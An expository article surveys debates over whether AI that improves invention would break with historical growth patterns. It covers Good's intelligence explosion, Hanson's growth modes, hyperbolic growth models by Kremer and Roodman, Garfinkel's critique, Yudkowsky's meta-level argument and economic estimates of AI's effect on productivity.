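# Does technology that improves invention itself mark a new kind of break in history?

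## The claim, and what would count as a break

Most inventions, such as a better plough or a new drug, give people something new to use but leave the work of inventing much as it was. A few make inventing itself easier, and one whose main use is to do this is a *method of invention*. The *inventing process* is the people, tools, institutions and stored knowledge that together turn effort into new technology.

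Since the 1950s a number of mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have argued that machines able to do research would change how invention happens more deeply than any earlier technology, because they would change what creates products and not just the products themselves. On this view the past is a poor guide, because every historical growth curve comes from a world in which humans did the inventing, and none shows what happens when something else does it and gets better at it. Sceptics reply that people have always used tools to improve tools, so the historical record already includes this effect. The two sides often mean different things by a "break in history", and some of their disagreement disappears once those meanings are separated.

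### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) devoted one sentence to a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops making sense. Ulam's sentence is about technology and ways of life in general and does not mention machines that design machines. Von Neumann did consider such machines in a work on automata that build other automata, printed in 1966 after his death and quoted by Yampolskiy (2015) in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He thought there was a critical size below which the process of building degenerates and above which each automaton can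 produce others more complex than itself.

The British statistician I. J. Good made research by machines the centre of the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers quote Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some of them cite as Good (1966). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion* that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people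 how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit. The abstract adds that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones. Good's predictions of when this would happen were less reliable. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found that he had early on guessed 1978, at a cost of roughly half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used "singularity" for a switch from one steady rate of economic growth to a much faster one. He counted the coming of farming and of industry as earlier cases. Machines with human-level abilities might bring another. The printed article says that he expects this, but Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the opening was too bold and that his last draft had only said such a change "may" follow.

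That November Hanson began a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a company that makes tools for improving tools. Tools of type A help improve type B, B helps C, and C may help A again. Hanson pointed out that loops like this already contribute to ordinary growth. Yudkowsky answered that such loops had always run through a human brain that none of the tools could redesign, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove this fixed part. Both men thought a break possible. Hanson wanted to estimate its size from earlier transitions, but Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to extrapolate from past growth.

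### Growth rates, doublings and feedback

A growth rate is normally a percentage. An index that stands at 100 and grows by 2% a year gains 2 points in the first year and slightly more in the second, because the 2% now applies to 102. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is 35.0 years for 2%. If the rate stays the same, every doubling takes 35 years, and the growth is called *exponential*.

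The curve of such an index bends upwards, which people often call acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes between measuring it in absolute and relative terms. A rise from 2 to 4 is twice as large as a rise from 1 to 2 in absolute terms, but the two are equal in relative terms because both are doublings. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. The relative measure is the useful one for a claim about a break, because by the absolute measure a savings account at fixed interest would count as a runaway process.

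Growth speeds up in relative terms when the percentage growth rate itself rises. People who expect this usually cite feedback, where the output of a process returns as an input. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The speaker amplifies what the microphone picks up, the microphone picks up the louder sound, and the volume climbs in steps because the sound takes time to cross the room. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. The growth of any feedback loop therefore depends on how much each round adds and how long a round takes.

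Feedback can also die out. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, which its programmers then apply to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. He reserves the term *recursive self-improvement* for systems that get better at improving themselves. He would not count buying more memory for a computer, though a system that engineered a faster kind of memory might qualify. Ord uses the term much more loosely, to include cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. A report that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be true in Ord's sense without being true in Yampolskiy's.

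### Four meanings of "break"

**A jump in level.** Suppose a single discovery raises the index overnight from 100 to 1,000, and growth then returns to 2% a year. Life at 1,000 may be very different from life at 100, but the index still doubles every 35 years and stays at ten times its old path. At 2% growth it would have reached 1,000 anyway after about 116 years, so the discovery in effect brings the future forward by that much.

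**A lasting change in growth rate.** Suppose growth rises from 2% to 20% a year and stays there, so that the doubling time falls from 35 years to 3.8. The index doesn't jump on the day of the change, but a year later it has risen from 100 to 120 instead of the expected 102. This is what Hanson means by a singularity. In his figures, world output went from doubling about every 900 years to doubling about every 15, and he stresses how rare such changes are. In his reading of the record, fire, writing and computers all arrived within an existing era of growth and did not change its rate.

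**A change in the form of growth.** In both cases so far the index ends up with a fixed doubling time. In this one it never does. Let the first doubling take 35 years and each later doubling take 30% less time than the one before: 35 years, then 24.5, then about 17, then 12. The percentage rate keeps rising and in time passes any fixed rate, which makes the growth *super-exponential*. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

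35 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 35 / 0.3 ≈ 117 years.

The formula reaches infinity after about 117 years, because an endless series of doublings fits into that time. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called *hyperbolic*. Ord recounts a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers keep doubling computing speeds, and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the whole series ends after four years.

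Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Those who use these formulas mean that a hyperbola could fit the path better than an exponential over some large range, before some limit takes over. Thorstad accepts this reading but thinks the range is still far too large to assume. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

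The table sets the three cases beside plain 2% growth. The jump, or the change of rate, happens at year 0.

| Path of the index | First doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 35 years | 350 years | 700 years |
| Tenfold jump, then 2% a year | at once | 234 years | 584 years |
| 20% a year | 3.8 years | 38 years | 76 years |
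| Each doubling takes 30% less time | 35 years | 113 years | 116.6 years |

Although the hyperbolic path is in theory the most extreme of the four, it is the least impressive for a long time. It stays below the index growing at 20% for more than a century and overtakes it less than a day before the end. It is also hard to recognise early. An observer in year 60 would have seen 35 years of growth at 2% followed by about 25 years at 2.9%, and could easily mistake the change for a modest, permanent improvement.

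**A change in who or what does the inventing** is the break described in Good's abstract, where machines design all later machines. The change comes in degrees, and at the far end people contribute nothing. Today, computer scientists use ever better software to write ever better software. Yampolskiy calls this at most an indirect form of self-improvement, because the scientists themselves stay the same.

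Machines could replace all human researchers without changing the index's growth. Suppose that people do all the research at the start, that machines replace them over twenty years, and that the problems get harder, so that each doubling of the index needs twice as much research effort as the last. If the machines' total research effort doubles every 35 years, the index keeps growing at 2% a year, with no jump, new rate or new form. The assumption about difficulty is plausible. Thorstad cites work by economists on Moore's law, the observed doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained the doublings by putting vastly more labour and money into research.

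The growth rate rose enormously with industrialization, while people still did the inventing. So evidence that AI systems are taking over research does not by itself show that growth will change, and steady growth does not show that people are still in charge of research.

### A continuous path can be a fast one

Much of the argument over AI has concerned "takeoff", the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research group, describes two ways to define the speed of a takeoff. Bostrom uses duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

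Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. The index that moved from 2% to 20% would already be growing faster than that, and most people living through such growth would not call it slow. The hyperbolic index eventually reaches infinity, but it also passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because its eighth doubling takes 2.9 years and no doubling takes less than a year until the eleventh.

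A continuous change has no sudden jumps, but it can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, where every point on the face is close in height to the points beside it, yet the slope is very steep. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems within another year. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* argues that the last stretch could be short because a company whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. If those workers did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Both are projections that depend on assumptions about research.

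HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports a study by Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT, who examined thousands of real work tasks across the US economy and found that AI capability was rising quickly but steadily. This is evidence against a sudden jump in capability on those tasks, but the rate of improvement could still rise.

### What the argument has to assume

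Good wrote as if an intelligence explosion followed from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but it also depends on substantial further assumptions. Different kinds of break rest on different premises. Thorstad, for example, rejects the hypothesis of runaway machine intelligence but considers weaker economic claims contentious but worth serious attention.

1. **The inventor has stayed the same until now.** Writing and science helped people to think, but did not redesign the brain that does the thinking. The claim that the past is a poor guide depends on this. If earlier methods of invention changed the inventing process deeply, then history does contain comparable cases.

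2. **Machines can do the research.** They must do enough of it that the supply of human researchers no longer sets the pace. A change of inventor needs this premise and no other.

3. **A better machine is better at designing its successor, and by enough.** The philosopher David Chalmers made this step explicit. As Yampolskiy reports, Chalmers argued by induction that if one AI can build a slightly more capable one, and that one another, the series arrives at superintelligence. His proof assumes a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.

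4. **The gains outrun the growing difficulty.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones go first, and each later catch takes longer. A change in the form of growth requires the machines' rising ability to more than make up for this.

5. **No slow step holds up the loop.** If every round includes an experiment or a factory process that takes a year, faster thinking will not bring the round below a year. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time per round itself shrinks towards zero.

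6. **The acceleration lasts.** World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one famous model of 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. For Thorstad it is therefore not enough to show that machine intelligence is growing fast now. The growth must continue through several factors of ten.

7. **The gains spread beyond AI.** A break in the history of AI becomes a break in economic history only if the rest of the economy speeds up as well. Hanson points out that even a spectacular advance in one small sector barely moves the total. He expects more from machines that can do most mental work, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries pays directly for wages. On his account such machines could raise the growth rate enormously even if they never became more intelligent than people, so a change of rate can do without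 the premise that each machine designs a better one.

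## The long record of slow and accelerating growth

The world economy now produces tens of thousands of times as much as it did when people began to farm, and most of that increase came after 1820. Economists disagree about the pattern of this growth. Some see a few long eras of steady growth, with rare and large accelerations between them. Others see one continuous acceleration from the start. Still others think the early figures are too poor to show which view is right. The answer matters because it determines whether economic growth has broken with its past before, and how often.

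### The figures and how scholars make them

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody recorded it before modern times, so scholars base the early figures on population estimates. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts his series in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For the foraging era before that date, Hanson describes in IEEE Spectrum a population that grew from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million modern humans over roughly 2 million years. The averages in the table are calculated from these figures.

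| Period | Change | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago to 10,000 BCE | Population from 10,000 to 4 million | 0.0003% | about 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE to 1820 | Output from $1.6 billion to $741 billion | 0.05% | about 1,300 years |
| 1820 to 2019 | Output from $741 billion to $73.6 trillion | 2.3% | 30 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | Output doubled | 3.7% | 19 years |

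The method works only if most people stayed close to subsistence until about 1800. There is some physical evidence that they did. In an essay for Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington, the economic historian Brad DeLong reports no consistent trend in human height between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. The typical person remained malnourished, though the rich ate better and their children grew four to six inches taller than working-class children.

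Estimates of output before 1800 therefore mostly reflect estimates of population. DeLong's series, which Hanson uses, even derives income per person from the rate of population growth, using a linear rule. Many of the population counts come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Any error in an ancient count carries over into the economic figures.

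The growth record is weakest for the foraging era. For everything before 10,000 BCE, Hanson's statistical work relies on two population estimates, one for 2 million BCE and one that he places at 750,000 BCE. The geneticists who made these estimates concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth between those dates. A doubling time of 230,000 years is a fair average for the whole period, but nobody knows whether growth was steady.

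### Hanson's growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of output with a handful of such modes. He fitted two formulas to 54 data points.

The first model adds four exponential terms. A slow term accounts for nearly all output at the beginning, while a faster term starts out tiny and overtakes it after a long time. The model's average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

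The second formula has three terms and joins an old part of the economy, x, to a new part, y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

At a = 1 this is plain addition. The switch from old to new is more abrupt when a is larger and more gradual when a is close to zero. Hanson's best fit, which had an average error of 1.7%, put a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and at 0.094 for industry. He thought this made sense, because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

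| Mode | Doubling time, four terms | Becomes the largest term | Doubling time, three terms | Becomes the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the three-term version, in which farming grows about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. By his account in IEEE Spectrum, the switch to farming took a few millennia, whereas the foraging population had needed about a quarter of a million years to double. The switch to industry took a few centuries, whereas the farming economy had doubled every 900 years. Each switch took less time than the old mode took to double, so somebody extrapolating from the previous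 doubling would have had no warning.

A new growth mode might still be visible early to someone who knew what to measure. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the spread of specialist knowledge was already growing quickly and later determined how fast the rest of the economy grew.

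The formulas have problems if taken literally. If the industrial term, which doubles every 15 years, is extended backwards from 1903 to the year 1000, it shrinks by a factor of about 10^18, to far less than the output of one person. The four-term fit also needs a 58-year mode that matches no particular period, and Hanson suspects it only smooths the passage to industry. The three-term fit avoids this, but its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, faster than output has grown in any decade. Hanson explained this in 2000 by saying that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition. In that case, his formula implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years in the run-up to 2020, but in Roodman's series it took 19.

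Hanson also tested how well the formulas would have forecast the twentieth century. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the four-term version predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late.

Hanson estimated how fast a next growth mode would be by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. The three-term fit then gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is this precise because it uses only three past speed-ups. One of them is the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, and Hanson says that brain size is not obviously comparable with output. With the four-term fit, the estimates range from under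 three weeks to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

His 2008 article gives a doubling time of a week to a month for the next mode, based on growth speeding up 60-fold in the last transition and 250-fold in the one before. But the article also says the economy now doubles every 15 years, and from there the same ratios give a doubling time between three weeks and three months. The shorter range fits the 6.3-year mode that has not appeared. His dates for the next mode are even less precise. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven, while the industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so by that count the next mode was overdue. If the industrial economy lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would begin around 2075.

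### More people, more ideas, more people

The rival reading needs no separate modes. It goes back to the 1960 model of an infinite population by 2026, in which the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had the growth rate of population rise with population itself. For a quantity y, their rule is

growth rate of y = s × y^B,

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Any B above 0 sends y to infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose Friday 13 November, which Roodman takes as a sign that they were joking.

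The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic mechanism in 1993. Suppose that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and that an idea, once found, is free for all to use. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of technology A is proportional to population P:

growth rate of A = c × P.

Now suppose that land is fixed. Extra workers on the same fields add less and less, so output is A × P^α with α below 1, and income per person is A × P^(α−1). In a Malthusian world, named after Thomas Malthus, any rise in income above subsistence lets more children survive, until there are enough mouths to bring income back down. For income to stay level, a 1% improvement in technology must bring about a 1/(1−α)% rise in population. Putting the two steps together gives

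growth rate of P = c × P / (1−α).

According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size, which is von Foerster's rule with B equal to 1. A larger population has more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. Kremer's own estimate of B, from data ending in 1960, was 1.22.

Roodman uses a toy economy to show why ideas matter so much to growth. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. Without the growth in technology, output would only keep pace with the other inputs.

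Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits a version of the rule to world output since 10,000 BCE. It adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that comes after it. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value each doubling takes 32% less time than the last, almost the same reduction as in the hyperbolic index that fell behind steady 20% growth for a century. Most of the real data points lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

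Roodman does not expect infinite output, because real innovations take time to spread. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the simulated economy explodes and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries.

He also tested whether the smooth curve can account for the Industrial Revolution. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The four points since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results should be scattered at random. Three high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend, which supports Hanson's view even though the result comes from the best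 statistical case against it.

### What the data before 1500 can support

The sharpest criticism of the smooth curve is that the early evidence for it is weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that Kremer's population figures for the period between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and he thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well.

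Garfinkel estimated B from population figures up to 1700 and got a plausible range of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes 0, so the figures are consistent with plain exponential growth. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had aimed mainly at the strict version of the hypothesis, in which B is 1. Garfinkel's range excludes 1, but growth keeps accelerating at any B above 0, and much of the range lies above 0. The early data therefore cannot show whether growth was accelerating or steady. Most of the acceleration comes from the last three centuries, where it is undisputed.

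Paul Christiano answered with a different calculation. Suppose that the world economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but the usual population estimates imply less than a hundredfold. So growth must have been slower in the earlier period and sped up well before industrialisation. The weak point, as Christiano recognised, is the figure for the year 0, which depends heavily on how many people were alive then. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives about a hundredfold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is far more believable, and the case for early acceleration nearly disappears.

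Archaeological data might help test the hyperbolic hypothesis. Garfinkel looked at several recent datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before, and judged the best-founded ones to be at least weakly in tension with it. Some use radiocarbon dates to estimate population, since a larger population leaves more datable remains. Roodman called this his favourite part of the work, because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Garfinkel was more cautious, giving about a one-in-three chance that such data are of no use on the question.

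The centuries after 1500 have better records, but they don't settle the question either. Maize and potatoes reached the Old World from the Americas then and probably caused much of the rise in population. A graph of population can't distinguish the effect of this lucky exchange of crops from that of a long-run feedback between people and ideas.

Because the data are so poor, conclusions depend heavily on prior expectations. Christiano favours the smooth curve partly because it has fewer parameters. Hanson's formulas each have eight, compared with two or three for a hyperbola, so they fit better partly because they are more flexible. Garfinkel replies that foraging, farming and industrial economies work so differently that it would be surprising if one simple equation described them all. He lists seven ways farming economies differed from modern ones, including their reliance on plants and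 animals for energy and the near absence of organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely, unless something caused all seven to change together. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries, though he admits that nobody has satisfactorily explained why.

### The demographic transition and the steady two per cent

One link in Kremer's loop broke during the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. One leading explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children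 and spent more on each.

Output kept growing because rising income per person replaced population growth as the main source of growth. In the United States, the leading economy for most of this time, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Railways, electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this period without permanently raising the long-run rate. Roodman describes the conventional forecast that follows from this, in which population growth slows or stops by 2100, poorer countries finish catching up, and world economic growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

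According to Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum, Maddison's data show relatively steady growth in world output from 1950 to 2003, which counts against a smooth hyperbola. Output doubled about every 15 years, or about three and a half times over the period. On a hyperbolic curve with B at 0.55, the doubling time should have shrunk by roughly three-quarters over that many doublings. Roodman accepts that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model implies, but he thinks it is hard to tell whether this is a permanent change or a century-long pause.

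Steady growth is also hard to explain. Standard models produce it only by assuming that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman finds that if every input responds to output, growth generally either accelerates without limit or dies out. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) similarly objects that theories of exponential growth typically need one parameter to have exactly the right value. Population, the natural candidate for an input that grows at a fixed rate, has not done so in the United States. Its growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, and growth in income per person did not fall with it. A large rise in research effort may have offset the decline.

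Some economists doubt that the underlying growth is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal steps. This pattern held across countries and periods. An index that gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at 100 but only 1% at 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion and find that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. Income per person also depends on capital and education, so it can grow at a steady percentage rate for a long time even when productivity does not. If these results are right, though, its 2% growth should not be expected to last without further increases in other inputs.

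For the more distant past, Philippon's model has the yearly steps getting larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These occasional breaks resemble Hanson's account more than Kremer's, but all three fall within four centuries and none comes near a hundredfold change.

### How many breaks there have been

In Hanson's account, the growth rate has broken twice since humans appeared, so a third break would be rare but not unprecedented. For Roodman, growth has been super-exponential for as long as there have been useful figures. Faster growth in this century would then be a return to the old pattern, and the calm since about 1950 is what needs explaining. Garfinkel is confident of only one break, around the Industrial Revolution, and a single case is little help in predicting when another will come. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician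 Cosma Shalizi that the technological singularity already happened in the long nineteenth century, and doubts that people will see such a profound change happen so quickly again.

The evidence for a break at industrialization is strong, since Roodman's own test detects it and the period has usable records. A break at farming is plausible, but the data are much sparser, and the steady growth before it is mostly an assumption. The modern slowdown in population growth is beyond doubt, and it removed the link that Kremer's mechanism depended on.

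The record also complicates the premise that the inventor stayed the same until now. In Kremer's model, individual inventors never improve, but growth still accelerates for thousands of years because a larger population has more inventors. The world's population grew from about 4 million at the start of farming to more than 7 billion in 2019.

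## Designing things and changing the designer

Yudkowsky's argument for a break is about an inventor that improves itself, which Kremer's model does not include. He published it in June 2008, five months before his long debate with Hanson. Economists had been writing for half a century about inventions that make inventing easier without improving the inventor. A microscope, for example, makes discoveries easier but doesn't make its user any cleverer.

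### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky begins by defining an optimization process as anything that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that travels, so a working car shows that some process searched for its design. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimization processes.

He then separates the *object level*, the things being designed, from the *meta level*, the process that designs them. Before humans existed, the object level included cats and dinosaurs. The meta level was mutation, sexual recombination and selection, a process far simpler than a cat.

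Animal brains hardly mattered as designers before humans. What a cat learns during its life is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Human brains were the first that could design almost anything and, through language and writing, build on earlier designs. They were also much faster than natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

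In Yudkowsky's account, both processes stayed almost the same while their products accumulated. Genes evolved, but they rarely altered how evolution works. People developed the sciences using brains with the same structure as those of the first farmers. This is a *protected meta level*, a designing process that its own products do not change. Progress can still accelerate, because one discovery makes others possible. Yudkowsky compares this to someone jumping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper can keep reaching better islands even though their legs never change.

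A few changes did alter the process of design itself. Sex added the mixing of two parents' genes to the older cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Writing and science changed how people think. Yudkowsky considers these changes shallow compared with the complexity of a brain, yet he credits them with opening new epochs in which everything moved faster. An AI that could redesign itself, down to its machine code, would go much further, because it could change every part of itself that does the designing. The laws of physics would still be fixed, and at first so would the machine code, but neither does any designing.

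That is why he rejects forecasts that extrapolate from past growth curves. He would rather plot design effort against the quality of the resulting designs. Suppose each year's work improves a design by a tenth of the effort put in. A designer who always supplies 100 units of effort adds 10 points a year, so a design that starts at 100 reaches 200 after ten years. If the design is itself the designer, its effort grows with its quality, and it reaches 259 in the same time. The relation between effort and improvement is the same in both cases, but growth is linear in the first and exponential in the second. Feedback therefore changes the curve, but whether it leads to an explosion depends on how hard the later improvements are.

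Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that each equal step of improvement might need exponentially more work. He replied that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that humans emerged without each step taking exponentially longer. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single lineage, the only one whose members could ask the question, and because evolution, rather than the brain itself, did the designing. Yudkowsky described the whole argument as reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions.

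Hanson took the argument to imply that the largest accelerations in history should coincide with changes to the meta level, and he thought the record did not fit. Yudkowsky said he had not meant anything so simple. He argued that the speed of progress depends on how many good improvements lie close to the current design, how many resources go into the search for them, and how efficiently the process uses those resources. A discovery can therefore matter enormously even if it doesn't change the designer. He also admitted that the boundary between levels is vague. He thought it was a matter of taste whether the first cells changed the meta level, and when he came to DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

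Changes to the meta level have also been very rare, and one reader wondered whether most of them break things. Yudkowsky argues that they are rare in nature because evolution has no foresight. A trait must be useful within a generation or two, so it cannot spread merely because it would speed up evolution a thousand generations later. An engineer could choose such a change deliberately, but might still find it hard to make. Hanson pointed out that a system may have full power to change itself without the wisdom to do so usefully.

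### Methods of invention

In 1925 the philosopher A. N. Whitehead wrote that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the invention of the method of invention. The economist Zvi Griliches used nearly the same phrase for hybrid corn in 1957, because breeders could use the technique to produce new varieties for many places. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, trace the concept to these two writers.

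Economists usually call a technology *general-purpose* if many industries use it, it keeps improving rapidly, and it leads to further innovation wherever people adopt it. The last criterion makes a general-purpose technology easy to confuse with a method of invention, which makes the search for new designs itself easier. The electric motor is the classic example of a general-purpose technology. It gave engineers a great deal to invent, such as new machines and factory layouts, but they went about inventing much as before.

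A technology can be one, both or neither. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) sets this out as a grid, which Bontadini and colleagues later adapted. The table combines examples from both works.

| | Narrow use | Use across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventing stays much the same** | Industrial robots, the Bessemer steel converter | Steam power, electricity, self-driving vehicles |
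| **Inventing becomes easier** | Hybrid corn, genetically engineered laboratory mice, software for reading brain scans | Computing and communications, deep learning |

According to Cockburn and colleagues, only a few earlier inventions belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Their example is the optical lens. It was useful in spectacles, but it had a larger effect through microscopes and telescopes, which let people see things that nobody had been able to see before. Such tools lower the cost of research and change which questions researchers can ask.

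They expected deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data, to do the same for any research that depends on prediction. They describe Atomwise, a company whose networks predict how candidate drug molecules will behave, so that chemists can choose which ones to test. At the time, no drug found in this way had reached the market. Deep-learning publications shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009, which is good evidence that the technique was spreading but much weaker evidence that it made research more productive. They call their discussion of deep learning largely speculative. The chapter also predates AI systems that carry out research tasks themselves.

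Bontadini and colleagues try to measure AI's effect on growth. Their model has an upstream sector that produces knowledge, such as software and research, and a downstream sector that uses it. If AI makes the upstream sector more productive, the economy gains once from cheaper knowledge and again from using more of it. If upstream productivity grows 5 percentage points faster a year and the sector makes up 10% of the economy, the first gain adds half a percentage point to annual growth. Software production is now about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam-engine production reached that share only about a century after the steam engine was introduced, so they expect AI to affect growth sooner than steam did.

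Their central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, and about 0.3 points in Europe. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, productivity would double in 23 years instead of 35. That would greatly improve living standards, but the change is far smaller than either of Hanson's transitions. The model could not have produced ever-faster growth, because its long-run forecast assumes that the economy settles into a steady state. They also believe that AI is already visible in American productivity figures, where software accounted for half of growth from 2017 to 2024, but that figure includes software unrelated to AI.

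### A ladder of depth

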